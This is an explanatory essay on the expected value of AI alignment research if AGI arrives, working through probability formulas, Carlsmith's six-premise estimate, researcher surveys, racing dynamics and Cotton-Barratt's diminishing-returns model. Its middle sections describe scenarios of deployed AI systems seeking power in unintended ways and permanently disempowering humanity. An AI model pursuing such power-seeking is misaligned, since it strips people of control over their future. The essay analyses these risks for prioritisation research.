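# The expected value of AI alignment research if AGI is going to arrive

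## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment research is technical work that aims to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals that their makers, or humanity as a whole, intend. Some philosophers, charitable funders and researchers rank it among the most valuable things anyone can do now. In short, they argue that artificial general intelligence is coming, that its arrival may be catastrophic for humanity, and that alignment research can lower the chance of catastrophe.

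*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that superintelligent AI may be a major source of existential risk, so anything that lowers this risk has extremely high expected value. This is one version of the argument that alignment research is valuable because AGI is coming. In that argument, "coming" can mean at least three things and "valuable" can mean two.

### AGI, alignment and existential catastrophe

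Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. It arrives when someone builds it and puts it to use. McAleese mostly discusses superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Others prefer "transformative AI", which is defined by its effects and means AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasts for these are not interchangeable, since a system could transform the economy while still failing at many things that people do easily.

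The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with Andy Fitch about his book *The Precipice* (2020), says the hope behind alignment is that if we give AI systems goals that match ours, they will build our ideal world when they build their own. He adds that the people working on this have found it much harder than one might have thought.

McAleese gives several reasons to expect alignment to be hard, most of them from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals. A trivial goal, such as counting the digits of pi, is far easier to program than human flourishing. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources, including resources that people need to live. In a race between developers, one who ignores alignment has less work to do and may finish first. McAleese acknowledges that these are arguments from first principles, because nobody has experience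 with superintelligent systems. He also acknowledges that more capable models may understand instructions better, which would make alignment easier.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) defines it as the end of Earth-originating intelligent life or a permanent and drastic curtailment of its potential. Ord gives Fitch two examples in which people survive. In one, a disaster ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever. In the other, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and nobody can ever escape it. An AI that took control and left people alive but permanently powerless would presumably count too. A disaster that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation recovered.

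In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out another problem with using extinction alone as the definition. Humanity will eventually go extinct whatever happens, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is going extinct too early.

### Expected value and marginal value

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a bicycle worth £400 has a 5% chance of being stolen this year, the expected loss is £20. A lock that cuts the chance of theft to 1% reduces the expected loss to £4, so the lock is worth £16. It is worth that much even though it will probably make no difference, since most likely no thief will come. The case for alignment research has the same structure, because the research may have been worth paying for even if it turns out to have been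 unnecessary or useless.

Now suppose the owner considers a second lock, which would cut the chance of theft from 1% to 0.8% and so save 80p in expectation. The two locks together are worth £16.80, an average of £8.40 each, so an owner who paid the average for the second lock would pay about ten times what it is worth. The marginal value of a unit is what it adds, given the units already in place. For research, those units include the work that other people will do anyway.

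The difference is large in the case of AI. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe this century at about 10%. McAleese notes that this figure already allows for a serious effort to prevent one. If superintelligence arrived with no alignment work behind it, he thinks the chance could be 90% or higher. Both numbers are personal judgements, and they do not cover quite the same event, since Ord's also includes the possibility that no such AI appears this century. Taken at face value, they imply that alignment work as a whole, together with whatever else Ord was counting on, removes about 80 percentage points of risk.

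One more researcher may remove less than an equal share of the 80 points, because others may already have taken the easiest problems or been about to solve the one the newcomer picks. The marginal value can also exceed the average, since the newcomer may find what everyone else missed. A student choosing a career or a donor choosing a grant needs the marginal figure, but people arguing for alignment research often quote figures that bear only on the total.

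### Step risk and state risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as some condition lasts. A step risk is one that humanity incurs once, when it passes from one condition to another. Ord calls a step risk a "transition risk".

Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that if nobody works on deflecting them, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is another year of exposure. The hazard rate is the probability per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance of catastrophe within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*. A hazard rate of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century.

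Crossing a rope bridge is a step risk. Waiting ten minutes before crossing does not make the crossing more dangerous, and spending that time checking the ropes may make it safer. Whether it is better to take a step risk early or late therefore depends on what people do with the time and what else might happen to them while they wait.

The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. McAleese argues that the danger jumps when the first superintelligence starts to operate and doesn't grow after that, because either the catastrophe has happened or the superintelligence is aligned and can prevent all the others. The argument depends on the ability to prevent other catastrophes, which McAleese treats as following from what "aligned" and "superintelligent" mean. But a system could be both and still lack the power to remove every other danger, or people might refuse to let it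 try.

AI risk may also not be all of one kind. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes the conventional picture as one of *decisive* events caused by highly advanced systems, and contrasts these with an accumulative kind of AI catastrophe. Such accumulating harm would behave more like a state risk, and it would not end once AGI had arrived safely.

The two kinds of risk meet in an analogy from Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Each day without surgery brings a small risk of death, and the days add up. The surgery brings a large risk, once, and a much longer life if it succeeds. Bostrom then puts numbers on it. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person now alive has 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives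 a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%. This is a very high tolerance for risk, and it comes from a narrow comparison. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and at this stage he compares launching immediately with never launching at all, leaving out the option of waiting until the operation is safer.

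### Three meanings of "AGI is coming"

Bostrom's patient can refuse or at least postpone the operation. People who argue for alignment research from the premise that AGI is coming often assume that humanity can neither refuse AGI nor delay it. McAleese wrote in 2022 that most earlier research had tried to predict the arrival date as if it were fixed and inevitable, and had paid less attention to which date would be best. But a person can predict a date without thinking it is fixed, and "AGI is coming" can mean several different things.

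The weakest claim is that AGI will arrive some day. If it does, someone will need to have solved alignment by then, but whether that work should start now or in fifty years remains open.

A speaker may instead mean that AGI will arrive soon. In that case alignment research is urgent, and, as McAleese observes, safety research on current machine-learning methods is more likely to apply to AGI. But AGI can be close and still avoidable.

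Or the speaker may mean that AGI will arrive whatever anyone does. Someone who believes this has no reason to try to prevent AGI, and should compare only projects that could make its arrival go better. The claim doesn't imply any particular date. The Sun will also burn out whatever anyone does, but that is too far off to need preparation this century.

For setting priorities, the *arrival premise* is the assumption that AGI will arrive whatever the person reasoning does. This is weaker than the claim that nobody can stop it. A graduate student choosing a thesis topic can truthfully say that her choice will not decide whether AGI arrives. But the premise can be false for a government. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin (2026), Ord thinks that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence.

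Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a philosophical precursor of the premise. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* traces it to a 2009 essay and two works from 2014. The essay, *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is longer than the article of the same name mentioned earlier. In it, Bostrom conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funders can speed up one capability and delay another. But he suggests that as long as research in general continues, someone will reach the neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress will make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. This can take a long time. People had both wheels and luggage for thousands of years before wheeled suitcases appeared in the 1970s.

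Bostrom says the conjecture could fail if some capability is physically possible but too difficult for any effort, however prolonged, or if it depends on one particular technology that nobody ever develops, even though research continues elsewhere. One can also accept the conjecture and expect that research will some day stop. Applying the conjecture to AGI also requires assuming that AGI is possible, and even then it covers only the building of AGI. Arrival includes use, and Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability does not imply using it.

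So the conjecture lends support to the claim that AGI will arrive some day, but it gives no date. In the shorter article, Bostrom asks people who doubt that radical technologies will come whether they think the technologies will never be feasible or only that they won't arrive in, say, the next fifty years. Many disagreements about AGI would be clearer if people answered that question first.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

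Someone could grant that AGI is coming, in any of these senses, and that alignment research helps, and still think that the money would do more good elsewhere. To compare problems, effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money) commonly use a test with three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives already. One common version multiplies them:

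good done per extra pound = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra pound)

The units in the middle cancel, leaving the marginal value of a pound. Suppose two problems are equally large, and 1% more resources would solve the same fraction of each. The world spends £10 million a year on one and £1 billion a year on the other. An extra £1 million is a 10% increase for the small field and a 0.1% increase for the large one, so it does a hundred times as much good in the small field. The example is weakest in assuming equal tractability. A field can be small because capable people looked at it and found nothing useful to do.

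Alignment research scores highest on scale. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) argues that, under many theories of value, even relatively small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. The score on neglectedness changes over time. McAleese described research on existential risk as generally neglected in 2022, but each new researcher or grant makes the next one slightly less valuable. Tractability is by far the hardest of the three to judge. Nobody has yet succeeded or failed at aligning a superintelligence, so there are no past attempts from which to estimate how much another year of research would help.

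## What assuming arrival changes in the calculation

Someone deciding whether to pay for alignment research has to allow for three kinds of future. AGI may never arrive, it may arrive safely, or it may arrive and cause an existential catastrophe. Let *P* be the probability that AGI arrives, and let *q* be the conditional risk, meaning the probability of existential catastrophe from AI given that AGI arrives. Call the values of the three futures *V0* (no AGI), *Vs* (safe AGI) and *Vc* (catastrophe). The expected value of the future is then

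*EV* = (1 − *P*) × *V0* + *P* × [(1 − *q*) × *Vs* + *q* × *Vc*].

### How research enters the formula

More research can change this sum by changing *P* or by changing *q*. (It might also improve a safe future and so raise *Vs*, but that complication can wait.) If *r* is the amount of research, differentiating with respect to *r* gives the marginal value of research as the sum of two terms:

arrival term = (d*P*/d*r*) × [(1 − *q*) × *Vs* + *q* × *Vc* − *V0*]

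safety term = *P* × (−d*q*/d*r*) × (*Vs* − *Vc*)

The arrival term is the effect of research on *P*, the probability that AGI arrives, multiplied by how much better or worse a world with AGI is, on average, than a world without it. Alignment research might raise *P* by making AI products more reliable and so more profitable, or lower it by uncovering a danger that persuades a government to intervene. The safety term is the reduction in the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives, multiplied by the difference in value between safe AGI and catastrophe, and then by *P*.

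With Bostrom's figures for the heart patient as example values, *V0* is 40 years of life, *Vs* is 1,400 and *Vc* is zero. If *P* is 80%, research that lowers *q* by one percentage point is worth 0.8 × 0.01 × 1,400 = 11.2 years of life expectancy for each person. If the same research also raised *P* by one point, and *q* were 10%, the arrival term would add 0.01 × (0.9 × 1,400 − 40) = 12.2 years. A person who thinks humanity could have a long and good future without AGI would set *V0* far above 40, which could make the arrival term negative.

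If AGI will arrive whatever anyone does, research can't change *P*, so the arrival term is zero and *V0* drops out. *P* is 1, so the safety term becomes 0.01 × 1,400 = 14 years. Someone who accepts the premise no longer has a reason to ask how good life without AGI would be, though Bostrom's 97% threshold came from comparing life with and without AGI.

A person can hold one of these assumptions without the other. A graduate student choosing a thesis topic can ignore the probability of arrival, *P*. But if she thinks arrival is at most 50% likely and still sets *P* to 1, she at least doubles her estimate of her work's value for no reason.

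If alignment research only matters when AGI arrives, a person can assume arrival when choosing between two alignment projects, because *P* multiplies the value of both and cancels. The assumption doesn't work for choosing between an alignment project and malaria nets, which save lives whether or not anyone builds AGI.

### How much the assumption adds

Setting *P* to 1 multiplies the safety term by 1/*P*. For someone who already puts arrival at 80%, the factor is 1.25, which is small next to the other uncertainties in the calculation. For a sceptic who puts it at 5%, the factor is 20. On Bostrom's figures, the sceptic values a one-percentage-point cut in *q* at 0.7 years per person, and assuming arrival raises this to 14. A sceptic who grants arrival for the sake of argument and then compares alignment with other causes has conceded nearly all of the disagreement, because the comparison uses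 14 years instead of 0.7.

Even the factor of 20 holds only if the sceptic's *q* doesn't change. If she gives AGI a 5% chance because she thinks today's methods can't produce it, then to assume it arrives, she has to imagine a route that she considers unlikely and may know little about. She has a poor basis for estimating how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived by that route.

Few experts are as sceptical as that. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. The Institute's definition of AGI is demanding. In every mainly non-physical occupation,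 the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The 80% is not quite a value for *P*, because the question was about what panelists will agree on. They could still be arguing about the definition long after AGI existed, or declare that it had arrived before it had. Questions that ask people to predict a panel's opinion are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the same panel, because of an error involving that kind of framing.

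A value for *P* also needs a date. If the panel eventually agrees that AGI exists, the median expert gives a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%, which are rough because the medians may come from different experts. So assuming that AGI will arrive by 2039 multiplies the value of work that matters only in that case by 5, rather than by the 1.25 that follows from assuming only that AGI will arrive eventually.

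The wording of the question can matter even more than the date. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, most recently in December 2024, with results published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers gave even odds that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. The gap was larger in the 2023 survey, at more than 69 years according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). For arrival by 2042, the tasks question gives a multiplier of 2 and the occupations question a much higher one. AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are so far apart.

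Other forecasts from 2026 concern slightly different events. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in May Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In an October poll of 103 AI researchers by the trade publication Cybernews, covered in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists and only 3.9% that nobody can build it. The poll was small and defined AGI fairly loosely. Setting *P* to 1 doesn't change the calculation for the 22.3%, since they think AGI has already arrived.

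### Carlsmith's estimate with arrival assumed

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one route to catastrophe into six premises, which makes it easy to see what assuming arrival does to a real estimate. He was then at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. His subject is AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that model the effects of gaining power over people. He gave a probability for each premise by 2070, assuming that the ones before it are true:

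1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
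6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 5.1%, which he rounds to about 5%. If the first premise, which he puts at 65%, is certain, the other five multiply to 7.9%, or about 8%. This is 1.54 times (1/0.65) the original figure.

Whether 8% is right depends on what "arrival" means. Carlsmith's first premise is only about feasibility, while arrival means that someone builds AGI and uses it. Also treating his second premise as certain, that people will have strong reasons to build the kind of system he worries about, gives 9.9%. But most of his doubt about that premise comes from the possibility that much of the work people want done won't require planning and strategic awareness. AGI could then arrive in some other form, perhaps as a collection of specialised systems, without anyone having a strong reason to build the kind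 he worries about. Someone who assumes only that AGI will arrive should therefore stay closer to 8% than to 10%.

Carlsmith remarks that his numbers would be higher if he assumed that sufficiently advanced systems will be developed. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without saying how much each premise had changed. Making the first premise certain would only bring the old total to 8%, so he must also have come to think that such systems would be more dangerous if developed than he had previously thought.

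The step from 5% to 8% is small compared with Carlsmith's own uncertainty. He says his central estimate moves between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and that low and high guesses for each premise give totals between about 1% and 40%. He also worries that the answer depends on the number of premises, so in an appendix he reduces the argument to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. That version gives 7% when the first premise is certain. The agreement between the two versions is somewhat reassuring, although he deliberately kept them consistent.

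### What AI researchers say about the risk

Carlsmith thinks the people he discusses these questions with are heavily selected for concern about them. Surveys of AI researchers draw on a wider group. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. In one of several questions about extreme outcomes, AI Impacts asked them how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to human extinction or a similarly lasting and grave loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

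Portfolio reports that the median answer in the newest survey was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The median doubled from 5%, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. When three versions of the question are pooled, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

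Each answer has to be divided by that respondent's *P* to give *q*. The question sets no deadline and doesn't tell respondents to assume that AGI arrives, so their answers already include whatever chance they give to its never arriving. If *P* is 80%, a median of 10% becomes 12.5%. With no deadline, the right *P* is probably higher than 80%, which makes the correction smaller. The choice between the median and the mean matters more. An expected-value calculation that gives every respondent's view equal weight should use the mean, which is nearly twice the median.

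The opposite mistake is to treat the 10% as a conditional risk and multiply it by *P*, which counts twice the chance that AGI never arrives.

AI Impacts also asked in 2023 about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, its term for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. That question assumes the machines exist, so it is closer to asking for *q*, and we would expect gloomier answers. But IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's a Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports that 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%, compared with 41% to 51% on the questions that named extinction or disempowerment directly. These results can be consistent, because the direct questions also cover disasters from less advanced AI, but they suggest that the wording affects people's answers at least as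 much as assuming arrival does.

The sample also has problems. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the newest survey and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts sampled. The leader of the surveys argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings. But even a perfect sample would show only what AI researchers believe about an event that nobody has observed.

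Individual researchers have recently given higher figures over shorter periods. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% within a decade not unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Dividing by *P* matters more when an estimate has a deadline. If someone gives extinction from AI a 10% chance within ten years, and AGI an even chance of arriving in that time, their estimates imply a 20% risk of extinction in that decade if AGI does arrive, unless some of the 10% comes from AI short of AGI.

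Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable and claims of this kind are not. Her objection applies as much to Carlsmith's premises as to Hubinger's 10%, and it is a good reason not to treat 8% and 10% as different findings. It doesn't show that the risk is low, since a low estimate would be just as hard to test.

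### If competition makes AGI unstoppable

All these calculations hold *q* fixed while *P* rises to 1. That may be wrong, depending on why a person expects AGI to arrive. Suppose she expects it because companies and countries are competing too hard for anyone to stop. The same competition gives developers a reason to skimp on safety, so the risk given that AGI arrives *because nobody can stop it* would be higher than the risk given that it arrives at all.

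Carlsmith describes how this could happen. Making a system safer may cost money or make it less capable, which researchers sometimes call an "alignment tax". Without strong coordination, developers who accept these drawbacks fall behind those who don't. International Business Times quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that people there understand the stakes "but they are locked in a race to get there first". That is one former employee's account, but it fits the argument because it describes people who keep racing even though they understand the danger.

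Suppose, for illustration, that half of the worlds in which AGI arrives are racing worlds, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the other half, governments could have stopped AGI and allowed it only after careful work, and the risk is 5%. The average risk given that AGI arrives is therefore 10%, but someone who assumes that AGI is unstoppable has ruled out the careful worlds and should use 15%.

The probabilities of Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises would also have to change. He gives the fourth only 65% partly because he expects early accidents and thinks people may respond to them in time. He gives the fifth only 40% partly because the world might respond effectively after a disaster. He notes that accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have avoided human cloning mostly for ethical reasons. Someone who believes that no accident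 could halt AGI should give those examples less weight. Raising the fourth premise to 80% and the fifth to 55% would increase the risk from 8% to 13%, if the first premise is certain. Neither should be raised to 100%, though, because a society that can't stop AGI might still be able to recall a dangerous product or ban one type of system.

There is little evidence on how large this effect is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks from AI over 2025 to 2030. If the world carried on as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. If people took pragmatic precautions, the number fell to five, including weapons and cyberattacks. So the experts think the danger depends heavily on how people handle AI. But the study counted a million deaths, or $100 billion in losses, as catastrophic, which is far short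 of existential.

Estimates of extinction under unrestrained development are higher but harder to interpret. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a 70% chance within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. It also reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without that condition, so much of the gap between Williams and the surveys may reflect who was asked rather than the condition. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an average of 50.5% from the audience at a Harvard event, who were asked before it began and answered a version of the AI Impacts question with the word "unimpeded" added. But people who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most.

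The inference also fails for people who think AGI is inevitable for some other reason. Bostrom's completion conjecture, for example, relies on the idea that many routes lead to any important technology, and humanity could follow one of them slowly and carefully.

The safety term contains the rate at which research lowers *q* but not the level of *q*, so a higher conditional risk in a race would not by itself make alignment research worth more there. If research removed the same share of the risk everywhere, it would be worth three times as much at a risk of 15% as at 5%. In a race, it might remove a smaller share, because developers may not use what the researchers find.

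A project might remove a tenth of the risk wherever developers adopt its results. In the careful worlds, where the risk is 5%, the project lowers it by 0.1 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.45 percentage points if the chance of adoption is 90%. In the racing worlds, where the risk is 15%, the project lowers it by 0.1 × 0.2 × 15 = 0.3 points if the chance of adoption is only 20%. The project then does less good in the racing worlds despite the higher risk. The two reductions would be equal if the chance of adoption in the racing worlds were 30%.

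The value of alignment research therefore depends partly on whether developers in a race would use it. They might well adopt a training method that made a system safer without adding expense or delay. They would be less likely to adopt a test that delayed each release by six months, even if it caught more problems. Someone who expects AGI because nobody can stop the race has reason to prefer a modest improvement that racing developers would adopt to a thorough one that only careful developers would.

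## How much additional research lowers the risk

The value of additional alignment research depends on how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe, not just on how high that risk is. Suppose two people both put the risk, given that AGI arrives, at 40%. One thinks there is a 60% chance that alignment is so easy that developers will manage it anyway, and a 40% chance that nobody can do it. On her view, adding another researcher would not lower the risk. The other thinks that alignment is hard but solvable, and that the field may narrowly fail to solve it. On his view, another researcher could be very valuable.

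### If alignment turns out to be easy

Some researchers have recently become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, from March 2026, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can learn from repeated failures at alignment, because progress is smooth and no single new model will put its makers decisively ahead. He also thinks language models learn to understand human values from the human writing they are trained on. In 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether anyone could get AI to understand human values.

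In January, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment, so if he is right, all future alignment research can reduce extinction risk by at most 5 to 8 percentage points. That is still a lot of risk, but much less than people had in mind when they expected near-certain disaster without alignment work. Others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, still fear that there won't be enough time to learn from failures before AGI arrives.

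### A model for problems of unknown difficulty

In 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to quantify the range between easy and impossible for one-off problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest power of ten. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values, which is close to part of the alignment problem.

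In the model, every problem has a difficulty *D*, the total amount of work needed to solve it, and any less work achieves nothing. Nobody knows *D* in advance, so we have to spread our probability over a range of values. Cotton-Barratt suggests, as a rough test of real ignorance, that no tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years, should get more than about 30% of the probability.

A simple way to represent such ignorance is a *log-uniform* distribution. It gives the same probability to each tenfold range between the lowest plausible difficulty, *x*, and the highest, *y*. If the world does a total of *z* units of work, then

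chance of success = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of the total adds the same amount to the chance of success, so going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 helps as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. This is what people mean by *logarithmic returns*. Differentiating gives the contribution of one more unit:

marginal chance of success = 1 / (*z* × ln(*y*/*x*)).

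One more unit of research changes the outcome only if the difficulty lies between *z* and *z* + 1, which becomes less likely as other people do more work.

Cotton-Barratt also considers someone who knows nothing about the difficulty, not even a plausible range. This leads to a Pareto distribution instead, but the marginal chance is still a constant divided by *z*. However, a Pareto distribution implies that the problem is certainly solvable, and alignment may not be. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that no amount of research would be enough should halve the model's estimate.

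### A worked example

Suppose the research needed to solve alignment is log-uniform between 100 and 10 million researcher-years, and that people will have done 10,000 researcher-years by the time AGI arrives. The range covers five powers of ten and 10,000 is two above the bottom, so the chance of success is 2/5, or 40%.

Dividing the 40% chance of success by 10,000 researcher-years gives an average of 4 in 100,000 per researcher-year. But one more researcher-year adds only 1/(10,000 × 11.5), or about 9 in a million, which is about 4.6 times less. The average is higher because the first 1,000 researcher-years already gave a 20% chance of success.

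If failing to solve alignment leads to an existential catastrophe with probability 30%, one more researcher-year lowers the risk by 0.3 × 8.7 in a million, or about 2.6 in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, that reduction saves about 21,000 lives in expectation. People disagree about whether anyone should act on such a small chance of personally making a difference.

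The range of 100 to 10 million is a guess, and so is the 10,000. Changing them gives:

| Difficulty (researcher-years) | Work done by arrival | Chance of success | Risk removed by one more researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10 million | 10,000 | 40% | 2.6 in a million |
| 100 to 100,000 | 10,000 | 67% | 4.3 in a million |
| 100 to 1 billion | 10,000 | 29% | 1.9 in a million |
| 1,000 to 10 million | 10,000 | 25% | 3.3 in a million |
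| 100 to 10 million | 1,000 | 20% | 26 in a million |
| 100 to 10 million | 100,000 | 60% | 0.26 in a million |
| 20,000 to 10 million | 10,000 | 0% | none |

Raising the top of the difficulty range from 100,000 to 1 billion, a factor of 10,000, cuts the answer by only a little more than half, while raising the amount of other work from 1,000 to 100,000 cuts it a hundredfold. Cotton-Barratt notices the same thing when he compares his model with the test of scale, tractability and neglectedness. The answer depends on the logarithm of the guessed difficulty, so a bad guess rarely changes it by more than a factor of about ten. The bottom row of the table is an exception because if alignment needs at least 20,000 researcher-years and AGI arrives after 10,000 have been done, one more makes no difference.

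The example also leaves out the years that researchers have already worked without solving the problem. Suppose they have done 5,000 of the 10,000 researcher-years. The difficulty must then be between 5,000 and 10 million researcher-years, and the chance of success by arrival falls from 40% to about 9%. Yet one more researcher-year becomes more valuable, lowering the risk by 3.9 in a million instead of 2.6, because we have ruled out the cases where the problem is easy and the extra work would have been unnecessary.

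For most research problems, extra work mainly makes the solution arrive sooner. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt applies his model to nuclear fusion. He assumes that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. An extra dollar is then worth about $22, because the world can expect fusion slightly sooner.

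Unlike fusion research, alignment research has a deadline. A solution found a year after AGI arrives may be useless, and one found five years before may be worth little more than one found just in time. The fusion formula therefore can't simply be reused. The question in the worked example is instead whether one more researcher-year would be enough for the field to solve alignment before AGI arrives.

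### Whether research really has logarithmic returns

The model introduced in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* assumes that success is all-or-nothing, which a reader on LessWrong questioned. The assumption is probably unrealistic for alignment, because a technique can make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. Much alignment research aims at improvements of that kind.

Cotton-Barratt argues that returns should still be roughly logarithmic in a field with many different problems, because people tend to start with the problems that take the fewest resources to solve. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that science produces first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources going into it grow exponentially. We would expect this if each doubling of resources produced the same amount of progress. Approvals of new drugs in the United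 States follow a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt accepts that there may be other reasons for it.

However, *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* objects that such arguments partly assume their conclusion. They get diminishing returns by assuming that some lines of research are many orders of magnitude more promising than others, and that researchers can tell which.

Additional researchers may also contribute more in new fields than in old ones. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with its total number of contributors. The relation was logarithmic in mature fields, but in new fields the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total. If progress in alignment followed a square root, the marginal researcher-year would be worth half the average, instead of 4.6 times less. Since alignment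 is a young field, the worked example may be too pessimistic here, though the number of first-rate contributors is a crude measure of progress.

### What one career adds

People who estimate the value of a career in AI safety often start from the average benefit per researcher. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* divides the total benefit by the number of researchers. Its median estimate is 12.5 billion years of life shared among 2,500 researchers, or 5 million years each. Its cautious estimate is 8.3 million years shared among 10,000, or 830 each. Spread over a career, the median estimate comes to about a million years of life for each year of work, and the cautious one to about 40. The estimates are so far apart that a correction factor of 4.6 hardly matters compared with the other guesses.

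An EA Forum estimate from 2022 also used averages. It calculated the value of a career under several sets of opinions, most with fairly slow timelines. The author gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, 20% within twenty and 50% within fifty. In the scenarios where safety research could plausibly matter, the author gave the field a 10% chance of averting a disaster, and divided that chance by the number of researchers. The author concluded that only someone with a specific combination of confident beliefs could think the work unimportant, for example that the field will have plenty of staff, that it is very unlikely to help, and that humanity will almost certainly go extinct soon anyway.

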